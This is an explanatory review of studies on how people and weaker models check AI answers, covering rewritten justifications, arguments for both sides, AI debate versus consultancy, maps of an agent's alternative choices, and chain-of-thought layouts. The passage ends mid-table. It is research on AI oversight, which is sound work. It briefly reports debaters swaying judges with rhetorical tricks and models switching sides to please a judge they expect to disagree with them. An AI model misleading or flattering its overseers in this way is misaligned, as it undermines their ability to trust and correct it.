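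Stronger models may make their mistakes sound more convincing. But a model that is nearly always right also makes very few mistakes to measure. DeepSeek-V3 was right 98.5% of the time on MATH500, so it got about three of 200 questions wrong, and those three determine half of its score. They probably also come from the hardest questions, where raters would struggle with anyone's justification. Llama4-Maverick, which was right 90.3% of the time on MATH500, is an exception to the trend. It had the highest score of any model there, 0.833.

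Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through training and describe the models' error verifiability as stagnant. In their full results, however, the score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the raw and finished versions of both models, on all four sets of questions. Nearly all of the rise came from correct answers becoming easier to confirm. On average, wrong answers became no easier to catch.

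### Rewriting a justification after comparing it with others

Zhu and colleagues developed reflect-and-rephrase, a method meant to make errors easier to catch. It uses alternative solutions to look for weak points in the solution shown to the reader.

In the "reflect" step, a model receives the question, the main solution to be checked and several alternatives. It reports whether the final answers agree, where the important steps differ and which reasoning seems more reliable. It also estimates how likely the main solution is to be right and identifies any step that looks wrong.

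In the "rephrase" step, the model uses this analysis to rewrite the justification, pointing out likely errors where they occur and wording doubtful steps tentatively. It must keep the original final answer, even if the analysis suggests that the answer is wrong, and Zhu and colleagues instructed it not to mention the alternatives.

For the tablet question, the analysis might find that some solutions count the first dose and others don't. The rewritten justification could explain that 48 divided by 8 gives six gaps between doses, add that this may leave out the first tablet, and still give 6 as the answer. The patient would learn that the solutions differ on whether to count the first tablet, without having to read all five.

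The table shows how the method changed the error verifiability score. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to elicit confident but wrong answers from models.

| Model that wrote the answers | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | +0.040 | +0.027 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | +0.024 | +0.048 | 0.000 | −0.069 |
| OLMo2-7B | +0.061 | +0.083 | +0.006 | −0.027 |

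Scores on the two mathematics sets started between 0.73 and 0.78, so the gains are modest, but they appear for all three models. The largest improvement in any group was for Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K, where the original justifications led raters to reject 42.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted without a justification, and the rewritten ones led them to reject 60.6%.

The three AI models made all of these judgements. The 19 students saw only the original justifications, so the study does not show whether the rewritten ones help people.

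Rewriting alone does not explain the gains. When a model rewrote the justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language, scores on GSM8K fell for every model. Making answers sound less certain, without analysing them first, typically added less than 0.02 on the question sets where Zhu and colleagues tried it. It is still unclear how much the alternatives contributed, because reflect-and-rephrase both supplies alternatives and tells the model to look for errors. Having the model look for errors in a single solution might have worked nearly as well, but none of the comparison methods did this.

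The score can also rise when raters reject more right answers, because it gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For Llama3.1-8B on MATH500, raters became about 11 percentage points better at judging wrong answers. But they became 2 points less likely to accept right answers they had accepted on their own, and 5 points less likely to accept right answers they had rejected. If a model were right 90% of the time and these effects stayed the same, raters would catch about one more error in every 100 answers and wrongly reject about two more right answers, or possibly several more. For OLMo2-7B, however, all four groups improved on both mathematics sets.

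The method did not carry over reliably to factual questions. On TruthfulQA, the proportion of wrong answers that raters caught after first accepting them fell from 42.0% to 19.5% for Tulu3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can spot inconsistencies in calculations, whereas a factual justification consists of separate claims that each need checking. Shared errors may also contribute, because comparing alternatives that mostly repeat the same misconception could make a wrong answer look safer.

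Supplying outside information worked better. In a method called oracle-rephrase, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the justification, and the rewritten version included a visible note beside any claim that was wrong or that the stronger model could not verify. This raised the scores of all three models on both sets of factual questions by 0.026 to 0.086. These gains were also measured with AI raters, and they depend on a checker with more knowledge than the model that wrote the answer.

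Reflect-and-rephrase may help a reader judge whether an answer is right, but it makes the cause of the answer harder to find, because the rewritten justification mixes the original working with doubts that a model added later. The justification also leaves out the alternative solutions, so a reader cannot tell whether a warning came from a real disagreement or the rewriting model made it up. Running the method again with different alternatives could also produce different warnings. Showing the disputed step next to the solution that contradicts it would let the reader check the warning, though it would add a little reading.

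## Presenting arguments for opposing answers

Asking a model directly for a second answer is a more dependable way to get one than repeating the question. The model generates an argument that a claim is true, then one that it is false, and the reader sees both side by side. Researchers call the pair a contrastive explanation.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this that summer in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with 16 people using each of five displays. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool one another. The table shows how often they judged correctly, separating claims where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict from those where it didn't.

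| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| A one-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and a one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. Accuracy was not significantly higher than with the Wikipedia passages in either case.

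On these figures, that trade-off is worthwhile only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. At 60%, the loss on right verdicts (0.6 × 14 points) equals the gain on wrong ones (0.4 × 21 points). ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so readers would have done better overall with its one-sided explanations.

The pattern makes sense if people choose between the two arguments by how persuasive they are. Most people who read one explanation adopted its verdict, so their accuracy followed ChatGPT's. People who read two opposing explanations couldn't tell which verdict ChatGPT would have given, which was right 78% of the time, so they needed another basis for choosing. Si and colleagues found that the most common reason people gave (42%) was that one argument seemed stronger. Choosing this way helps only to the extent that the true side gets the stronger argument, and ChatGPT could often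 write a good argument for either side.

One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, with 2,326. The supporting argument repeated that rank, while the refuting argument correctly put him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia and gave the same number of wins, so a reader would have to look up the ranking to tell which was right.

Sometimes the model failed to argue for the opposing answer. In 27% of the reasons they gave, people said that both sides had pointed to the same answer. For example, in both arguments about a sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, the model acknowledged that there was more than one, which showed that the claim was false. Such agreement is a useful clue, but a model that is better at arguing for false claims would provide it less often.

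### How debate and consultancy work

Arguments printed side by side cannot answer each other. In a debate they can: two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a typical version:

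1. The judge reads a claim, decides whether it is true, and gives a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers tell one AI debater to argue that the claim is true and the other to argue that it is false. Both debaters have reference sources they can cite.
3. Each debater makes an argument, and the judge can then question either of them. This happens three times.
4. The judge gives a final verdict, a new confidence rating and written reasons.

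Consultancy, the comparison procedure, follows the same steps with only one AI system, the consultant. It argues for whichever answer the researchers assign, which is right about half the time. The judge can question the consultant, but nobody argues for the other answer.

Early experiments had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues did find a benefit when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

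### Judges who begin right and judges who begin wrong

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Experts had checked the 121 COVID-19 claims against scientific articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

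Debate made both groups about 7 points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues report a larger advantage for debate in the mainstream group (15.2 points) than in the sceptics (4.7 points), but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. They differ because consultancy made the mainstream group about 7 points less accurate and the sceptics 5 points more accurate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using subjects that people were less likely to have strong opinions about. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Claude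 Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no special access to the right answer.

Each participant in the five experiments judged only one debate or consultancy. In the main debate experiment, 92 people answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment.

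The next table separates judges who started with the right answer from those who started with the wrong one, because neither of these results shows who changed their mind. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the two studies.

| | Began right and stayed right | Began wrong and ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 240 of 283 (85%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 190 of 275 (69%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
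| Carro and colleagues, debate | 34 of 38 (89%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers about equally often, but far more people kept a right answer with debate. In 140 sessions of the COVID-19 study, a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had begun with the right one, and in 71 of those sessions the judge abandoned the right answer. In a debate, the judge would also have heard the case for the right answer.

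The result from Carro and colleagues is less certain than it looks. Their debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so it had more wrong answers to correct. Its final score of 57.6%, from 92 people, is not reliably better than guessing. Still, 19 of the 23 people who changed their answer changed it to the right one.

Carro and colleagues also asked participants about each broader topic beforehand, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. With debate, accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people whose general belief was true, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people whose general belief was false, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

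Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so people's confidence was only slightly informative after debate and misleading after consultancy.

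These comparisons make a single adviser look worse than it might be in practice, because the researchers had the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Based on figures from Rahman and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more often, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy when the adviser was right about 70% of the time, and exceed it on average when the adviser was right more often than that. Debate would still protect people better when the adviser was wrong, which matters most if the AI might be trying to mislead them.

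### When the judge is another model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use models as judges too. Carro and colleagues tested several, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions without a debate, so a debate could add little.

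To imitate people who start with a wrong belief, the researchers also told models to answer as someone with either a true or a false view of the broader topic. The table shows how many of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts were right before and after it read the arguments.

| What the judge read | Told to hold the true view | Told to hold the false view | All verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same question | 181 → 185 of 198 | 26 → 16 of 198 | 207 → 201 of 396 |
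| Debate on a related question | 176 → 191 of 198 | 29 → 11 of 198 | 205 → 202 of 396 |
| Consultancy | 184 → 150 of 200 | 22 → 42 of 200 | 206 → 192 of 400 |

In the second row, the debate pushed each group of judges further towards the view it already held. Judges with the true view gained 15 right answers and judges with the false view lost 18. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall total fell by only three, from 51.8% to 51.0%. Consultancy instead pulled both groups towards the middle.

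This weakness may not apply to all AI judges. With the same kind of instructions, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%). The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned view but to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. Some of the results may therefore reflect how each model balanced those two demands more than how it weighs evidence.

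Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges more promising. GPT-4o was 78.5% accurate when it judged debates in the role of a particular person, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The studies' results may differ because Rahman's debaters could cite sources. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to abandon an existing belief.

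In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models filled every role. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, running on the same strong model, decided for itself whether the solution was right and argued for that verdict. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's output.

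The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In these, it raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points, and the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. One of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, visibly checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

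Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, further rounds of argument changed at most 6% of verdicts. If this also held for people, a single critique could give them most of the benefit of a debate with much less reading, but Elasky and colleagues did not use human judges.

### Is a true case easier to defend?

Debate depends on a true case being easier to defend than a false one, and experiments with people give this some support. In the COVID-19 debates, judges changed their answers 117 times, 74 of them from wrong to right, even though more judges had begun right than wrong. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants became more persuasive.

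But the argument for the correct answer might win because of how developers train models, rather than because truth is easier to defend. Khan and colleagues note that training on human feedback had made their models better at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. A model without that training might defend a false answer just as well.

In an earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of truth and belief. They asked four models several times for their own views on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer, then had the models debate those questions. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had given. Truth cannot explain this, since neither side was objectively right.

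However, the debaters may have won with their own views because the judge shared them. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of which model argued for it. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated the ones that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can overcome the advantage of arguing for the truth. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers of the story had suspected. In most debates, one side also used a trick, such as extra length, professional-sounding jargon or faulty logic.

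The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. No single type of trick had a significant effect. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so tricks in general may work less well. Only about 30% of people could identify the side that had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

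People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Across both orders, they did only slightly better than guessing, so arguing for the true answer gave a debater little advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but each of the four stories always used the same order, so the two stories in which the real culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

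People who mentioned physical evidence in their reasons were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. This is consistent with Si and colleagues' experiment, in which people mostly compared the strength of the arguments and did no better than people who read the sources.

Theorists have tried to design rules under which honesty is always the best strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that this is possible under certain assumptions. If a claim is wrong, the opposing debater can efficiently find a flawed part of it to show the judge. But the judge still has to recognise the flaw, and the detective-story experiment suggests that people often miss flaws in persuasive arguments.

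### Arguments made to order

An argument for an assigned side is a weak kind of reasoning pathway, because the researchers chose the answer before the model started writing.

Suppose a model always says that the patient in the tablet example needs 7 tablets. If someone tells it to defend 6, it can still produce the line "48 divided by 8", and it could probably make a case for 5 as well. The patient might learn something from these arguments, such as that the first tablet is easy to miss. But the arguments would not show which answers the model gives when it isn't told what to defend, or how often it gives each one, as repeated ordinary runs would.

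Readers can mistake a contrastive explanation for a report of the model's own uncertainty. If they see a good argument on each side, they may conclude that the model could have given either answer, when it would have given the same one every time. Arguments written on request can help someone judge whether an answer is right, but they are poor evidence of what caused the model to give it.

Some researchers let models defend their own answers for this reason. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, describe arguing for an assigned side as role-playing. They asked pairs of small models questions about images and held a debate only when their answers differed. The judge was a language model that could not see the image and relied on the debaters' descriptions and arguments. On the disputed questions, the four debaters' initial answers were right 31% to 55% of the time,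 compared with about 59% to 61% for the judge.

These debates present real disagreements, but they can't catch mistakes that both models make. If both models give 6 tablets as the answer, there is no debate. An assigned opponent would have to argue for another number, so it is useful when the aim is to find errors rather than to learn the model's own answer.

Even when a model can choose its side, it may not defend its own answer. In an experiment on contested questions, Carro and colleagues described to the models a judge who was likely to disagree with them, then asked which side they wanted to argue. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Researchers who want a model's own view should therefore probably not tell it who will be judging.

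## Showing the choices an agent did not make

In most of the experiments so far, each question had one right answer. But an agent's task often has several possible answers, and the right one depends on facts the user never mentioned. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher reads through the agent's steps, checks the price it found against the aquarium's website and tells it to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, the teacher has to pay a surcharge, because the agent had priced every child as a state resident and some were not.

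The price was correct for the request as the teacher wrote it, so the teacher could not have found the problem by checking the price against the website. The teacher could find out where the children lived, but didn't know that it mattered. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call a result like this task-valid but not user-valid.

### Why the action log doesn't help

An agent's log typically lists the pages it opened and the buttons it clicked, with comments on what it was trying to do. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check such a log, using a real version of the aquarium task. Twelve employees of a technology firm used Magentic-UI, a system with an agent that operates a web browser, to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent consistently used the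 prices for families from outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The aquarium's website has a box to tick for resident prices. Leaving it unticked is not an action, so a list of the agent's actions does not show it. On the website of the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, the same agent consistently priced visitors as residents. The choice seems to have depended on the website's layout rather than on anything about the family.

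People also miss errors that do appear in the log. In six of the twelve attempts, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed. In a second study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. One of them described the limits of this kind of checking: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

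To address this, the researchers ran a third study with 12 new participants, using an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions next to the log. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary log. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary log. Readers can see from a list of assumptions that a choice exists, but not how much the result would change if the agent had chosen differently.

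If an agent instead asked the user about every choice, it would interrupt them often, and some choices only come up once the agent has reached the website.

### Running every reasonable combination

Statisticians also make many small decisions when they turn raw data into a result, such as which people to leave out, and a published study usually reports only one set of them. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed listing the reasonable options for each decision, running the analysis for every combination and reporting all the results. Readers can then see how stable the finding is and which decisions it depends on.

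They demonstrated the method on a study which had reported that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. They identified five arbitrary decisions. One was which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, for which they found five options in published work. Another was whether a woman who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" is single, which had three. The number of combinations was

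$$5\times2\times3\times3\times2=180$$

Sixty of these were inconsistent, which left 120. Only seven of the 120, including the combination in the original study, gave a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. If there were no effect, about six would be expected to do so by chance.

AI agents can easily produce this kind of variation. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents analyse survey data on whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state. They told some agents to hold pro-immigration views and others anti-immigration views, and told all of them to be rigorous. The first group tended to report positive effects and the second negative ones. Another AI model checked the agents' reports on this and three other questions for major errors, and 86% passed.

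The choice of how to measure immigration mattered especially. Agents that counted the immigrants already living in a country mostly found negative effects, while those that counted new arrivals more often found positive ones. A reader with only one report would see a sound analysis and might never think of the other measure.

### The grid

An Agentic Path Map displays the alternatives after the agent has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built theirs as a grid, following a chart that statisticians use for multiverse analysis. Each column is one complete path, with its result at the top, and the columns run from the lowest result to the highest. Each row is an option, and a filled box means that the path used it. Clicking on a box brings up the reason for that option. For the aquarium, with invented prices, a small grid might look like this:

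| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total price** | $820 | $950 | $1,180 | $1,410 |
| State residents | ■ | ■ | | |
| Non-residents | | | ■ | ■ |
| Weekday | ■ | | ■ | |
| Weekend | | ■ | | ■ |

The teacher can see that residency affects the price more than the day does, and can look for the column that fits the class. The teacher would have to do this before the agent buys anything.

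### The experiment

The researchers tested the grid on data analysis. They recruited 48 people, mostly through their university, who knew some statistics but not enough to build a multiverse analysis themselves. Each person considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether a group of capuchin monkeys is more likely to win a fight if it is larger. For each question, the researchers used nine analyses designed by human experts, with results ranging from negative to positive, and presented them all as the work of an AI agent.

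For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or the highest result, along with its code, a list of the choices behind it and the reasons for them. For the other question, half of the participants saw a grid of all nine analyses, and half saw a grid of the three with the lowest, median and highest results. Before and after seeing the analyses, participants used a slider to mark the relationship they thought most likely and the range they thought plausible.

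The main measure was Weight of Advice, which is how far a person moves towards a displayed result as a share of the distance they could have moved:

$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\text{final belief}-\text{initial belief}}{\text{displayed result}-\text{initial belief}}$$

A score of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it. If someone starts at 2, sees a single result of 10 and finishes at 8, their score is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.75. If they instead see results of −6, 4 and 10 and finish at 4, the formula uses the upper extreme, 10, because they moved upwards. Their score is then (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.25.

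The table shows the average difference that seeing several analyses made, with the range of values that the researchers' statistical model considers plausible.

| Measure | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance of final belief from the median result, in standard units | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Width of the range people thought plausible, as a share of the slider | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
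| Reading time, in seconds | +138 | +103 to +173 |
| Mental load from the difficulty of the material (1 to 9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Mental load from the way it was presented (1 to 9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Useful mental effort (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

People put less weight on the extreme result (a standardised effect of −0.63) and finished closer to the median (−0.38). Both effects are large by the researchers' standards. But people also spent more than two extra minutes reading and had a higher mental load.

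Showing people nine analyses had little clear advantage over showing them three. People who saw nine put slightly less weight on the extremes and finished slightly closer to the median, but with 24 people in each group, both differences could easily be due to chance. Three may be enough for a reader, although an agent would still have to run all nine to find the lowest, median and highest.

### What the experiment can tell us

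The experiment measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has seen, rather than accuracy, because neither question had a known true answer. The researchers treated a large move towards an extreme result as a sign that the display had misled someone. This is reasonable if there is no reason to think the analysis behind that result was better than the other eight.

The bigger problem is that the single result was always an extreme one. In the worked example, someone who trusted the AI completely and adopted the middle of whatever it displayed would score 1 with the single result and 0.25 with the three. They would also finish exactly on the median after seeing three results and far from it after seeing one. Both main findings could therefore appear even if nobody thought any harder about the analyses. A group that saw only the median analysis would have helped to separate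 the effect of harder thinking from that of simple trust, and might have finished as close to the median as the people who saw the grid.

A smaller problem is that the scoring formula divides by the distance between the initial belief and the displayed result, so scores can be very large, positive or negative, when the two are close. Someone who starts at 9.9, sees 10 and finishes at 9 scores −9. The researchers removed scores below −0.5 and above 1.5, a step that was not in their preregistered plan. Negative scores should come mainly from people who saw one result, because people who saw several could normally move toward an extreme result in either direction. Removing the lowest scores would therefore raise the single-result group's average and widen the gap between the groups. Removing the high scores could have widened or narrowed it. The finding about distance from the median does not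 depend on this formula.

The range of values people called plausible also hardly widened on average, even though they saw analyses that disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Some may have treated the grid as a vote and settled on the middle, as participants in the Nobel laureate experiment did with three passages.

The median of the four invented prices is $1,065, which nobody would pay, so it doesn't help the teacher. The teacher needs the column that matches the class, and can find it by asking where the children live. The participants had no such private knowledge about monkeys, so the experiment did not test the main benefit suggested by the aquarium example.

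The study does support the claim that people need help thinking of alternatives. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or statistical model. One said they would try other approaches but wasn't sure "what exactly those would entail".

### Alternatives for open-ended questions

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to questions such as "Should we fear death?" An answer depends on choices about how to approach the question. One could consider whether death takes something valuable from the person who dies, and conclude that we should fear it. One could also start from what it is like to live knowing that one will die, and conclude that death gives life its urgency.

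Their system shows these choices as a tree. Each branching point is a question with several options, and each path ends in an answer. A user can choose options one at a time and watch the set of possible answers shrink, or start from an answer and trace back the choices that lead to it. The tree contains many different answers, unlike a tree drawn from a single chain of thought.

Three AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 build the tree. One writes it, another runs six checks and a third repairs whatever fails. In one check, a model tries to generate a plausible option that is missing from a branching point. Another check looks for any option that commits the user to more than the option's wording states. The researchers adjusted the system with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet, one expert for each of three domains. The checks then agreed with the experts on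 91% of new test cases.

Fifteen students tried it, five in each domain. They first did a task with an ordinary method, either ChatGPT (for philosophy and poetry) or a ranking of four sample answers (for AI alignment). They then returned to the task with the tree.

| Domain | Task | After using the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | Write a short essay defending a position | One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one restructured the essay and one added open questions |
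| AI alignment | Describe how an assistant should respond to a controversial request | Two changed their ideal response, two kept a refusal but added to it and one added factors to consider |
| Poetry | Gather material for a poem | Four said they had learned something about poetry and one had not |

The tree helped one participant in the alignment group trace many poor responses to a single questionable assumption. The request was for help with a blog post about curing cancer with a product made from cow urine. The participant noticed the assumption near the top of the tree and asked whether they could reject everything below it at once. The link between the responses would be hard to see in a list of separate answers.

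Others found the tree overwhelming. One philosophy student worried about "losing the plot", and one of the poets objected that the ideas were not their own.

The study is small. Everyone used the tree second, so some of the revisions may reflect more time to think. The researchers relied on participants' own accounts and did not measure whether the essays or responses got better.

The tree also doesn't show how ChatGPT reached its answers, because separate agents built it. The grid in the monkey experiment has the same limitation, since human experts designed its paths. As with arguments written on request, neither display is evidence that an agent considered and rejected an alternative.

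### Who chooses the alternatives

Somebody has to decide which options are reasonable enough to include, and that decision can determine the result. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a dispute between two research teams that each ran its own large set of analyses on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link with well-being is small, and the other concluded that there is a substantial negative link for girls who use social media.

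The choice of options also determines which result looks typical. Suppose the aquarium grid had a column for every day of the week at the resident price but only one column for non-residents. Seven of the eight columns would show resident prices, and the price for a class from another state would look unusual. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this as an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely one, even though its frequency depends on how finely someone divided the options.

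Miao and colleagues turn a result's position among the alternatives into a number, which they call the m-value. If $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection, the m-value of a reported result $t$ is

$$m=2\min\{P(T\le t),\;P(T\ge t)\}$$

A small m-value means that few analyses gave a result as extreme. One human research team reported a highly significant negative effect of immigration, but its m-value was only 0.03. This gives a reader a reason to ask why the team chose that analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis was wrong, since an unusual analysis could also be the best one.

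The m-value depends on which agents generate the collection. Miao and colleagues gave agents pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral instructions, because agents with one set of beliefs tend to miss options that others would try. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question for about $100. They then repeated the exercise with a different model. For 93% of the human results, the two collections agreed on whether the result fell in the most extreme 5%. This agreement is reassuring, although two models can overlook the same option.

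Automated checks for missing options have this weakness too. In the system that Ye and colleagues built, the same model writes the options and looks for gaps in them, so it could easily overlook a missing option for the same reason it left that option out.

An omission could do more harm in a grid than in a single answer. A teacher who sees one price may wonder what it assumes. If the grid covers weekdays, weekends and group discounts but leaves out residency, the teacher may conclude that the agent has thought of everything. Rohrer and colleagues warn that a multiverse can give an impression of completeness. The finding that people were more confident in wrong answers when they saw a list of assumptions also suggests this risk. But neither the grid experiment nor the study of the tree tested whether readers notice when an important option is missing.

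Including every option also causes problems. Ten decisions with two options each give 1,024 paths, and *The Comet Toolbox* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to brain imaging, warns that poorly justified options can hide a plausible effect. Rohrer and colleagues cite a case where much of the disagreement between analyses disappeared after a critic removed the analyses that did not address the intended question.

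Some researchers want others to be able to check how the options were selected. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes gathering options from many people, so that one team cannot quietly add or leave out paths. In *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* (2025), researchers list the options they identify, mark each one as defensible or indefensible, and can explain why. Someone else can then dispute an exclusion. In the aquarium example, a note that the grid covers only state residents would have been enough to warn the teacher. But the agent could have written that note only if it had recognised residency as a choice.

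## Redrawing one chain of thought as a tree or graph

A grid like the one for the aquarium tickets shows the reader more than one path and replaces a long log with a chart. If people check better with the grid, either change could be the reason. Other researchers have changed only how a single chain of thought looks on the screen, which gives some idea of how much layout alone can help.

### One solution in four formats

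Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students at two American universities check solutions to grade-school maths problems. In one problem, a bathroom is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and the task is to find its area in square feet. (It measures 5 feet by 10, so the area is 50.) Each student saw solutions in one of four formats:

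- Plain text gives the steps as ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text shows one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back.
- The program format turns each step into a line of simplified code. For the tile problem, one line might set the width to 10 × 6 inches.
- The graph puts each number in a box and joins the boxes with the operations that connect them. Lines would run from the tile counts to the width and length, and from there to the area.

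The three interactive formats also placed the problem next to the solution, listed its key numbers and gave each variable its own colour.

The wrong solutions came from a collection in which other researchers had planted and labelled nine kinds of mistake, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution so that all four formats could present the same content. Each student saw one correct solution and nine wrong ones, one for each kind of mistake. They marked each solution as correct or incorrect and named the faulty step in any they marked incorrect.

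| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
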